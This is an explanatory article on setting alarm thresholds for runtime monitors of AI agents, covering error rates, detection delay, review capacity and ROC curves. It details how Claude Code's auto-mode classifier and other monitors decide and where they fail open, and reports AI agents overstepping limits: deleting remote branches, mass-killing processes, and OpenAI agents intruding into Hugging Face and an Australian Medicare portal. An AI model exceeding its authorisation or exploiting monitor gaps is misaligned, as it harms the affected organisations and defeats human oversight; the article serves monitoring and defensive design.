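# Detection delay and false alarms in runtime monitors for AI systems: choosing and justifying an alarm threshold

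## What a runtime monitor does and how its errors and delays are counted

A runtime monitor is a program that scores an AI system's inputs, internal states or actions during operation and raises an alarm when the score crosses a chosen threshold. Engineers use monitors on image classifiers in vehicles and drones, on coding agents that run commands on a developer's machine, and on the logs of running servers. A monitor can raise an alarm on something harmless or fail to raise one on something harmful. It can also raise a correct alarm too late to be useful. The monitor's operating point is the rates of the first two errors at a given threshold, together with the delay.

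Most research has gone into the score rather than the threshold. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), an experimental study of monitors for image classifiers, notes that the field mostly reports measures that cover a whole range of thresholds. A high value suggests that a good threshold exists but does not show which one it is, and a monitor with good scores can still leave a system unsafe if its threshold is poor.

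### One action's path through a monitor

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and its "auto mode" replaces the human approver with a monitor. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from Anthropic's incident log in which a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code base). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local copies.

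Many actions skip the monitor, including file reads and searches, which cannot change anything, and edits inside the project, which are easy to review through version control. A remote deletion goes to a classifier, a language model that reviews the user's messages and the agent's tool calls before the command runs. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from this input so that they cannot bias the classifier toward approval. If the classifier blocks the command, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and calls the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

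The score and threshold are implicit in this design, because the classifier's first check answers only yes or no. Anthropic instructs that check to "err on the side of blocking", which acts as a low threshold. Many other monitors produce a number. If one gave the deletion a score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, it would raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.7, but at 0.9 it would not, and the branches would be deleted.

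A blocking monitor must give its verdict before an action goes ahead, so it needs a rule for when no verdict comes. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, an outside monitor has one second to answer before each tool call, according to preview documentation. By default, the tool runs if no answer arrives, so a monitor that is too slow misses harmful actions whatever its threshold. An administrator can change the setting to block the tool instead. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises that the action should not go ahead if the review times out.

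Other monitors run alongside the system or read its logs afterwards. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a synchronous mode, which holds back each piece of a model's output until it has been scanned, and an asynchronous mode, which sends output immediately, so inappropriate text may reach the user before the scan finishes. A monitor that reads logs afterwards has even more time. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones because they work under looser limits on latency and computation. However, they cannot stop what has already happened. Microsoft combines a check before execution with logs that administrators analyse later.

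The consequences of an error depend on the kind of monitor. A false alarm from a monitor that blocks actions interrupts legitimate work, while one from a monitor that reads logs takes some of a reviewer's time.

### Four outcomes on an assumed platform

Imagine a platform whose agents carry out 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all monitored items that are harmful, is then 0.01%. Suppose also that the monitor, at its current threshold, raises an alarm on 90% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones. An ordinary day looks like this:

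| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives, or misses) | 100 |
| Harmless actions | about 1,000 (false positives, or false alarms) | about 998,900 (true negatives) | 999,900 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that trigger an alarm, here 0.1%. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful actions that trigger one, here 90%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 90 out of about 1,090, or 8%. It is low because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one. Dang and colleagues treat "unsafe" as the positive class, as in the table, but warn that some of the literature treats "safe" as positive, which swaps the meaning of every term.

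Nobody has the full table for a real platform, because nobody knows which actions the monitor should have flagged but didn't. Anthropic estimated its full classifier's false-positive rate at 0.4% from 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It estimated the miss rate at 17% from 52 real "overeager" actions, where the agent does more than the user authorised, which means the classifier missed about nine of them.

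### What counts as one item

All these rates depend on what the monitor's owner counts. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that one network intrusion detector may count packets (small units of data) while another counts flows (whole exchanges between machines), so their error rates cannot be compared. Monitors for AI agents have the same problem. Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of joined commands as one action. If each of the platform's million actions contained four commands and the owner counted commands instead, the same 1,000 false alarms would give a false-positive rate of 0.025%, although nothing would change for the platform's users.

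Users mostly experience sessions. If a session has 500 harmless actions and the monitor errs on each independently with probability 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39.

The platform's million daily actions make up 2,000 such sessions, nearly 800 of which would have at least one false alarm. This figure assumes that false alarms are independent, but a user with an unusual, harmless tool may set off the monitor repeatedly. If false alarms came in clusters of ten per session, the same 1,000 alarms would affect only 100 sessions, or 5%.

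Error rates in practice are reported both per action and per session. The 0.4% false-alarm rate is per harmless action, while Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a refusal by the classifier. Some of those refusals are presumably correct. Still, if false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.4% of actions, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include at least one, so the two figures may describe much the same behaviour.

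Recall also depends on the unit, and is usually higher when counted per attack than per action. A monitor that flags half of harmful actions will flag at least one in 97% of attacks that contain five, if its misses are independent. However, the first few actions may have gone through before the monitor flags one.

### A single act and a lasting fault

Deleting a remote branch takes only a moment. A blocking monitor produces one verdict on the deletion and either catches it or misses it, so recall is a good measure of the monitor's performance. A memory leak, in which a program keeps taking memory without releasing it, continues until someone stops it, and each new log entry gives the monitor another chance to detect it. Almost any monitor will eventually catch a growing leak, so the measure that matters is detection delay, the time or number of steps between the start of the fault and the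 first alarm on it.

An agent that follows instructions planted in a web page may cause harm immediately, by sending out a password in its first command, or gradually, by copying files over an afternoon. For harm that builds up over many steps, OpenAI has described a monitor that reviews an agent's whole trajectory instead of one action and can pause the session and alert the user.

An evaluation that ignores delay can miss most of the difference between two monitors. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) used 34 tasks from DevOps-Gym, a benchmark in which an agent looks for faults such as memory leaks in system logs. The original benchmark scored only accuracy, while the new version fed in the logs in real time and also measured how soon the agent answered. Agents that reasoned while logs were still arriving were about as accurate as agents that alternated between reading and reasoning,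 but answered significantly sooner.

*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) models the start of a lasting fault as a change point, the moment when the data begin to follow a different distribution. Any alarm before the change point is a false alarm. A monitor that runs long enough will nearly always raise a false alarm, so the useful measure is the average run length, the mean time to the first false alarm when nothing is wrong.

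Suppose a monitor checks a server's memory once a minute, looks only at the latest reading and has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, independently. Its average run length is 1/0.001 = 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. The mean somewhat overstates the typical wait, since half of all first false alarms would come within 693 minutes. A higher threshold that cut the chance to 0.01% would raise the average to about a week.

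"False alarm rate" has two meanings. In intrusion detection it means the false-positive rate. *A Survey on Security Metrics* defines it this way, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) confirms that Stefan Axelsson, who wrote an influential 2000 paper on low base rates, did too. Veeravalli and Banerjee use the phrase for the reciprocal of the mean time to false alarm. For the server both equal 0.001, but the first is the share of harmless readings that trigger an alarm and the second is the number of false alarms per minute. If the monitor checked every ten seconds, the share would stay the same, but the mean time to false alarm would drop to under three hours.

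### Where the delay comes from

Between the start of a fault and the moment someone stops it, time passes in four ways.

Evidence has to build up until the score crosses the threshold, which can take hours for a slow leak. This is the part of the delay that the threshold controls directly, because a higher threshold takes longer to reach.

Computing latency is the time the monitor needs to produce one score, and it varies widely. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports a monitor that makes no calls to a language model and takes a median of 7 microseconds per trace (the record of one agent run), compared with 3.6 seconds of language-model time for the same trace. That monitor is useful for only one type of failure, errors in tool execution. Changing the threshold of a single check does not change its latency.

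Queueing happens before the alarm, when items wait for a busy monitor, and after it, when alarms wait for a person. The threshold affects the second wait because it changes the number of alarms. If the platform's reviewers can clear 1,000 alarms a day and 1,090 arrive, the backlog grows by 90 a day, and after ten days a new alarm waits almost 22 hours. A lower threshold can therefore trigger an alarm sooner but delay the response to it.

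After an alarm, software can refuse a command at once, while a person needs time to read and decide, and may decide badly after too many prompts. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The prompts were routine requests for permission, not alarms from a monitor, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Even so, the drop suggests that a threshold that produces many false alarms also makes people less likely to act on the correct ones.

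### Why moving the threshold trades one error for the other

Suppose harmless actions get scores that follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful actions get scores with mean 2 and the same spread. The curves overlap: some harmless actions look worse than some harmful ones. On the platform, three possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall | False alarms a day | Harmful actions caught, of 100 |
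|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | about 159,000 | 84 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% | about 22,700 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 15.9% | about 1,350 | 16 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 flags another 34 harmful actions and about 21,400 harmless ones, all with scores between 2 and 3. No threshold can flag only the harmful ones, because both kinds of action have scores in that range. To reach the 90% recall and 0.1% false-positive rate assumed earlier, the mean scores of harmful and harmless actions would have to be about 4.4 standard deviations apart.

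A better score moves the curves further apart. If harmful actions averaged 3 instead of 2, a threshold of 2.2 would give a false-positive rate of 1.4% and a recall of 79%, both better than in the middle row of the table.

Averaging more scores has a similar effect. Averaging four independent scores from the same source halves the spread of both curves, so with the threshold at 1, the false-positive rate falls from 15.9% to 2.3% and recall rises from 84.1% to 97.7%. However, the monitor has to wait for four scores, and the gain shrinks if their errors tend to be correlated. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a harder case, where a fault shifts the mean by only a tenth of a standard deviation. A threshold on single readings that allowed 0.1% false positives would catch 0.14% of the faulty readings, which is barely better than chance. In their simulated run, a test that accumulates evidence across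 readings detected the shift after about 500 readings.

A blocking monitor cannot wait for 500 readings of a single deletion, so any further evidence must come from the context of the action. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic does not report false-positive rates before and after the change, so part of the gain could come from the classifier blocking more actions overall. Extra text also does not always provide extra evidence. When Anthropic added the agent's explanations and tool outputs to the classifier's input, the classifier performed worse on Anthropic's overeager test cases.

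## Deciding how late an alarm may come and how many false alarms can be handled

Before comparing thresholds, the owner of a monitor needs to know how late an alarm may come and how many false alarms people can handle. The owner cannot get either limit from the monitor's scores, because the first depends on how quickly damage becomes permanent and the second depends mostly on staffing.

### The delay limit

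An alarm comes in time only if the response to it finishes before the damage becomes irreversible. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, formalizes this limit as the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the minimum time between a fault and a hazardous event that could follow from it if no safety mechanism steps in. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) explains that a vehicle's safety mechanisms must both detect the fault and react to it within that interval.

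A short explainer, *FTTI* (2024), gives 500 milliseconds as an example for unintended acceleration. Suppose cutting the engine's torque takes 200 milliseconds, which leaves 300 for detection. Suppose also that the monitor takes a reading every 20 milliseconds and needs another 10 milliseconds to score it. If the fault starts just after a reading, the monitor can wait for 14 suspicious readings in a row (290 milliseconds) but not for 15. Waiting for more readings prevents false alarms, so the owner will want to use most of the available time. If the torque cut took only 100 milliseconds, the monitor could wait for 19 readings.

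The system has to be safe by the end of the allowed interval, so the alarm has to come early enough to leave time for the response. Texas Instruments applies this rule to one of its microcontrollers, which has to detect a fault, respond and enter a safe state within the interval. The checks have to run often enough for all three steps to fit.

Because the interval is a minimum, a high percentile of the detection delay, such as the 99th, is a better number to compare with it than the average. If the interval is 300 milliseconds, a monitor that averages 200 but takes more than 300 on one fault in twenty is too late for that fault.

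Under the standard, engineers are supposed to identify the interval and divide it up, but *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) criticizes it for giving very little guidance on how. According to the 2024 paper, deciding when the hazardous event begins is currently a subjective judgement. The owner of an agent monitor has to make a similar judgement about when harm becomes permanent.

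An agent might start collecting customer records into an archive and upload the archive 40 minutes later. If reviewers take 15 minutes to get to an alarm, 5 to decide and 2 to cut off the agent's access, the alarm has to come within 18 minutes of the agent starting to collect records. If software paused the session at the alarm, the monitor would have almost the full 40 minutes, but every false alarm would interrupt somebody's work.

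### Actions that leave no time

Once the upload command runs, the records can't be recalled, so the interval for that action is zero. Only a blocking monitor can prevent this kind of harm. The table sorts some common agent actions by when their damage becomes permanent.

| Agent action | When the damage becomes permanent | Monitor that can still prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file under version control | Rarely, since the old version survives | One that reads logs afterwards |
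| Gathering records in an internal folder | When the records leave the company | One that runs alongside and can pause the session |
| Searching for credentials the user did not provide | When the agent uses one | One that runs alongside, if it is fast enough |
| Deleting storage that has no backup | Immediately | A blocking monitor |
| Sending internal data to an outside service | Immediately | A blocking monitor |
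| Turning off logging | Immediately, for events that then go unrecorded | A blocking monitor |

Anthropic sets a similar but stricter limit for Claude Code. Its classifier also blocks the credential search, presumably because the next step could follow within seconds. Anthropic reports that in one internal case, an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran, when an alarm a few minutes later would have been of little use.

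A command can be harmless or irreversible depending on the state of the system. A hard reset in the version-control program Git discards any work the user has not yet saved to the project's history, but does little damage if there is no unsaved work. Anthropic now gives the classifier the state of the repository before such a command, so that it can account for what the reset would destroy.

Owners can also create an interval where none exists. If the storage system keeps deleted files for 30 days, a monitor has up to 30 days to find a wrongful deletion. Holding outgoing email for ten minutes gives a slower and more accurate monitor time to read it. These measures are often cheaper than a better blocking monitor, but they cannot cover every action, and an agent with enough permissions might be able to undo them.

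### Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems during internal training and evaluation. The dates of two cases show where the delay came from.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11 to 13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI finds out | Alert on 19 July, connection made on 20 July | By 12 August |
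| OpenAI tells the affected organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| The organisation sees the message | 20 July | 11 September |

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed the first intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, when neither company knew whose agents were responsible. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the activity before the two teams connected.

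According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity in the research environment on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion. Staff traced the activity to an evaluation run, but the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised server offline, then resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The later intrusion used a different weakness, so stopping the June run might not have prevented it, but OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Lowering the alarm threshold does not help when staff have already received an alarm and judged it unimportant.

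OpenAI also took time to respond after it had made the connection. It blocked the evaluation on 20 July and had reportedly shut down all work with the family of models involved by 23 July, but on 29 July it found one more version to shut down.

An intrusion at Hugging Face spread during a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. A team that works only on weekdays can add more than two days to the delay, and changing the threshold cannot remove that added time.

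The Medicare case took far longer. An agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks after the access. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found it in a review of old activity begun after the Hugging Face incident. Four more weeks passed before OpenAI emailed the agency, at a public address whose inbox staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The email then waited another day and a half. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and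 said it should have handled its response better.

This intrusion caused two kinds of harm, with different limits on how late an alarm could come. The agent read the files immediately, so only blocking the action beforehand could have prevented that harm. But anyone else who found the weakness in the portal could still exploit it, and Services Australia did not confirm it until 15 September. An alarm in June could have shortened that exposure by almost three months.

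OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and gets an alarm if they misuse the internet. He said this had allowed OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales about another case within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is the company's own account, and two days would still be too slow for the first kind of harm. Finding old cases is also expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

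### The review budget

On the assumed platform, reviewers can read 1,000 alarms a day. At five minutes each, that is 83 hours of work, or between ten and eleven eight-hour shifts. If recall is 90%, the 90 correct alarms leave room for 910 false ones. The limit is

highest false-positive rate = (reviews a day − correct alarms a day) / harmless actions a day,

or 910/999,900 ≈ 0.091%. Harmful actions are so rare here that recall barely matters, and the limit stays close to 0.1% whether the monitor catches all of them or none.

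A team that runs at full capacity has no slack for busy periods. Suppose alarms arrive at random and the team works like one reviewer who finishes an alarm every 86 seconds, day and night. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 6 minutes at 900 alarms a day and 71 minutes at 990. The archive example allowed 15 minutes for this wait, so the owner would have to keep the total to about 950 alarms a day, which lowers the false-positive limit to 0.086%. Even that limit is optimistic, because false alarms tend to cluster and some alarms will wait much longer than the average.

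The review budget rules out many thresholds. The monitor with bell-curve scores from the previous section, where harmful actions average two standard deviations above harmless ones, needs a threshold of about 3.1 to stay within 1,000 reviews a day. At that threshold, it catches only 14% of harmful actions. An owner who finds this unacceptable needs a better score, more reviewers, or a way to remove false alarms before a person sees them. Hugging Face does the last of these, using a language model to separate real security signals from the daily noise.

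Alarms that no person reads do not count against the budget. The Claude Code classifier's false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce 4,000 false alarms a day on the platform, four times as many as the reviewers could handle. But the classifier sends its refusals back to the agent, which typically needs only one retry after a false alarm.

### How people respond to frequent alerts

A budget in reviews per day assumes that reviewers examine the thousandth alarm as carefully as the first. That assumption may not hold, because in Anthropic's August 2026 study of 1,053 paid testers, the testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

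Each tester saw one dangerous command, and together they caught 143 of the 1,053, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have caught 943. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to 5% as session length increased, while the classifier's did not change.

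Anthropic has an interest in the study's result, and the testers had no real project to protect, which may have made them careless. Anthropic reports the 89% without the classifier's false-positive rate in these sessions, so the operating point is only partly known. It also doesn't say whether it randomly assigned the position of the dangerous prompt. If it did not, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, in which case fatigue would explain only part of the drop.

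Data from ordinary use suggest the same thing. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The high approval rate is partly justified, since most permission prompts are probably harmless. Still, the contrast suggests that people read more carefully when requests are substantial and less frequent. Many users also avoid the prompts altogether. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. If an owner sets a threshold too low, users may disable the monitor, which reduces its recall to zero.

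Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% under the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Psychologists who study responses to alarms distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (carrying on with other work when none does). In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave 32 students a tracking task and a monitoring task, with an automated aid that made mistakes. An aid prone to false alarms hurt the students' overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance.

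An earlier experiment suggests how large the effect on compliance could be. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that for most participants, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true. If the platform's reviewers behaved the same way at a precision of 8%, they would act on about 7 of the 90 correct alarms a day. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the participants were busy with another task, while a reviewer's job is to investigate alarms.

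Frequent false alarms do not always make people less responsive to true ones. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined almost 500 real-world alerts about aircraft on conflicting paths, nearly half of them false. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but the study found no evidence that controllers ignored true alerts or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers had their own view of the traffic, so they could tell which alerts mattered, and they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. A reviewer who sees the agent's full session is closer to their position than one who sees only a single command and a score.

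### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

The delay limit and the review budget exclude some thresholds. To choose among the rest, the owner must assign a number to how bad each kind of error is. The calculation uses the likelihood ratio of a score, which is how many times more common that score is among harmful actions than among harmless ones.

Multiplying the likelihood ratio by the ratio of harmful to harmless actions gives the odds that an action with this score is harmful. An alarm is worth raising when the expected cost of staying silent (the chance of harm times the cost of a miss) exceeds the expected cost of the alarm (the chance that the action is harmless times the cost of a false alarm). Rearranged, the rule is to raise an alarm when

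likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (harmless share / harmful share).

Suppose a false alarm on the platform costs $5 in review and interruption, and a miss costs $5,000. The right-hand side is then (5/5,000) × (999,900/100), or about 10, so the monitor should raise an alarm on any score at least ten times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones. This means raising an alarm whenever the chance of harm is at least about 0.1%, so the great majority of alarms on scores near the threshold will be false even when the threshold is right.

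For the bell-curve monitor, the likelihood ratio of a score s is e^(2s − 2), which reaches 10 at a score of about 2.15. At that threshold, recall is 44% and the false-positive rate is 1.6%. The reviewers would face about 15,700 false alarms a day, far over their budget. Those alarms would cost about $79,000, and the 56 remaining misses would cost $280,000. With the threshold at 3.1, as the budget requires, false alarms would cost only $5,000, but misses would cost about $432,000. On these figures, the review limit costs the platform nearly $80,000 a day, which is a strong argument for hiring more reviewers.

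The threshold is only as reliable as the cost estimates, which are usually guesses. If a miss cost $50,000, the required likelihood ratio would drop to 1 and the threshold to 1.0, with about 159,000 false alarms a day. An owner should therefore recalculate the threshold for a range of costs to see how much it changes. The rule also requires that the likelihood ratio rise steadily with the score. Otherwise, a very high score might be less suspicious than a moderate one, and no single threshold would be best.

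Strictly, a miss should be counted as only the loss that an alarm would have prevented. If tired reviewers wrongly dismissed half of all correct alarms, each correct alarm would prevent only half as much loss on average, so the required likelihood ratio would double to 20 and the threshold would rise to 2.5. This correction is unnecessary if the alarm blocks the action automatically.

When a fault lasts, the cost of a miss grows with the delay. Suppose that at any given check, an agent is copying out customer records in one session in 1,000, and that this loses $100 a minute until someone stops it. Pausing a harmless session costs $20. If the monitor checks every minute and the next check will catch the fault, a miss costs $100, so the required likelihood ratio is (20/100) × 999, or about 200. If the monitor checks once an hour, a miss costs $6,000 and the required ratio is about 3.3.

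A monitor that checks often can therefore wait for strong evidence, provided the next check is likely to catch the fault. If each check caught only 10% of such faults, a missed fault would go undetected for another ten minutes on average, so a miss would cost $1,000 and the required ratio would fall from 200 to about 20.

In the archive example, by contrast, all of the damage comes at the upload. If the loss would be $10,000, waiting from the fifth minute to the sixth costs nothing, because an alarm at the sixth minute still comes in time. An alarm at the eighteenth minute is the last that leaves time for the response to finish before the upload, so a miss at that point costs the full $10,000 and the required likelihood ratio drops to about 2. A monitor can rarely determine when the agent started collecting records, so it cannot match its threshold to the elapsed time exactly. A practical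 substitute is the highest single threshold that produces an alarm within 18 minutes in nearly all test cases.

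## Reading ROC and precision-recall curves for a monitor

ROC and precision-recall curves show which operating points a monitor can reach. The owner can then rule out those that would exceed the delay limit or the review budget. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. An owner can draw both from the same set of scored and labelled actions.

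### Building both curves from 25 scores

Suppose reviewers have labelled 25 logged actions, 5 of them harmful and 20 harmless. The table lists the ten with the highest scores. The other 15 are all harmless and score below 0.41. Each row uses its action's score as the threshold, so the monitor raises an alarm on that action and every action above it.

| Threshold | Action with this score | Alarms | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
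|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Harmful | 1 | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.93 | Harmful | 2 | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.88 | Harmless | 3 | 40% | 5% | 67% |
| 0.81 | Harmful | 4 | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| 0.74 | Harmless | 5 | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| 0.69 | Harmless | 6 | 60% | 15% | 50% |
| 0.62 | Harmful | 7 | 80% | 15% | 57% |
| 0.55 | Harmless | 8 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.47 | Harmless | 9 | 80% | 25% | 44% |
| 0.41 | Harmful | 10 | 100% | 25% | 50% |

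The ROC curve starts at the bottom left corner, where the threshold is too high for any alarm. At each row down the table, a harmful action moves the curve up 20 percentage points, because it is one of five, and a harmless action moves it right 5 points. After the tenth row, the curve stays on the top edge as it moves right. Random scores would give a diagonal line on average.

The precision-recall curve uses the same rows but is jagged, because as the threshold falls, each harmless action flagged lowers precision and each harmful one raises it. Random scores would give a precision of about 20%, the sample's base rate, at any threshold.

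If the reviewers can handle five alarms from this sample, the lowest threshold they can use is 0.74. However, the fifth alarm is false, so a threshold of 0.81 catches the same three harmful actions with one fewer alarm to review. The owner would mark that threshold at a 5% false-positive rate and 60% recall on the ROC curve, and at 60% recall and 75% precision on the precision-recall curve. If the reviewers could handle seven alarms, recall would rise to 80%.

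An owner can draw the review budget as a line on either plot. On the platform, with 100 harmful actions and 1,000 reviews a day, the line on the ROC plot is almost vertical, at a false-positive rate just under 0.1%, and the monitor's operating point has to stay to the left of it. On the precision-recall plot, the line starts at the origin and has precision equal to a tenth of recall. Any point on or above it fits the budget. An owner who uses the cost rule from the previous section instead looks for the point where the slope of the ROC curve equals the required likelihood ratio.

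Owners who have results for only a few thresholds can fill in the gaps on a ROC plot by joining neighboring points with straight lines, because a monitor that picks randomly between two thresholds can reach any point on the line between them. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, show that straight lines don't work on a precision-recall plot. In their example, one threshold gives 5 true and 5 false positives, and a lower one gives 10 true and 30 false. Between the two, each extra true positive adds five false ones, so at 8 true positives there are 20 false positives and precision is 29%. A straight line between the two precision values would give 35%.

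### Precision at the platform's base rate

An owner can calculate precision at any point on a ROC curve from the base rate, as Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, point out. The formula is

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate).

If a monitor on the platform has 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, and the base rate is 0.01%, its precision is 0.00009/(0.00009 + 0.009999), or about 0.9%. It would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day.

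At a higher threshold, the monitor might have 70% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. Precision is then 70 out of about 1,070 alarms, or 6.5%. The monitor misses 20 more harmful actions a day but raises about 9,000 fewer false alarms, and the total is still slightly over the review budget.

When harm is this rare, precision is roughly the base rate times recall divided by the false-positive rate. Recall can't go above 100%, so most improvements in precision have to come from reducing false positives. Raising recall from 70% to 100% at the higher threshold would increase precision only from 6.5% to 9%, while halving the false-positive rate would increase it to 12%. For half the alarms to be correct at 70% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.007%.

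### When only the far left of the ROC curve is usable

Researchers often summarise a ROC curve by the area under it, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The 25-action sample has 100 pairs of one harmful and one harmless action, and the harmful action scores higher in 91 of them, so the area is 0.91. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

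The area under the ROC curve covers false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, but the platform can tolerate only rates up to 0.1%. One monitor can therefore have a larger area than another because it detects more at higher rates, which doesn't make it more useful to the platform.

We can compare the bell-curve monitor from the earlier sections, where harmful actions score two standard deviations above harmless ones on average, with a monitor that checks for known attack patterns. Suppose the pattern monitor gives the top score to 60% of harmful actions and to no harmless ones, and scores all other actions at random.

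| | Bell-curve monitor | Pattern monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Recall within the review budget | 14% | 60% |
| Average recall up to a 0.1% false-positive rate | 9% | 60% |
| Share of harm missed at a 5% false-positive rate | 36% | 38% |
| False-positive rate at 95% recall | 36% | 88% |

The bell-curve monitor has the larger area under its ROC curve, but within the budget it catches 14 harmful actions a day, compared with 60 for the pattern monitor. The two curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 4.5%. The bell-curve monitor is better only above that rate, where the platform would have at least 45,000 false alarms a day.

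The ranking of real classifiers can also depend on which curve is used. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, tested five tools that look for microRNA genes. On a test set of 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates, RNAmicro had the largest area under the ROC curve, 0.886 compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder. But MiRFinder had about twice RNAmicro's area under the precision-recall curve, 0.106 compared with 0.054.

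This kind of disagreement can occur only if the curves cross. Davis and Goadrich prove that, on the same data, if one classifier's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, so is its precision-recall curve.

One solution is the partial area under the ROC curve, which covers only false-positive rates up to a chosen maximum. Richardson and colleagues applied it to two models that predict which parts of an antibody bind to a target. The better model led by 0.02 on the full area but by 0.07 on the partial area up to a 10% false-positive rate. That maximum suits their field, but on the platform it would allow 100,000 false alarms a day, so the owner should set the maximum at 0.1%.

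Dividing the partial area by the width of the allowed range of false positive rates gives the average recall over that range, which is 9% for the bell-curve monitor and 60% for the pattern monitor. The Python library scikit-learn rescales the partial area so that random scores get 0.5, which would turn these figures into about 0.55 and 0.80. Comparing published partial areas therefore requires knowing the maximum false positive rate and the scaling used for each.

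An average over several thresholds is useful when the budget is uncertain. Once the owner knows the budget, recall at the highest false-positive rate it allows is more direct but difficult to measure. In the 25-action sample, a single false alarm makes the false-positive rate 5%. At a rate of 0.1%, even a test with 10,000 harmless actions would produce only about ten false alarms.

### "False positives at 95% recall"

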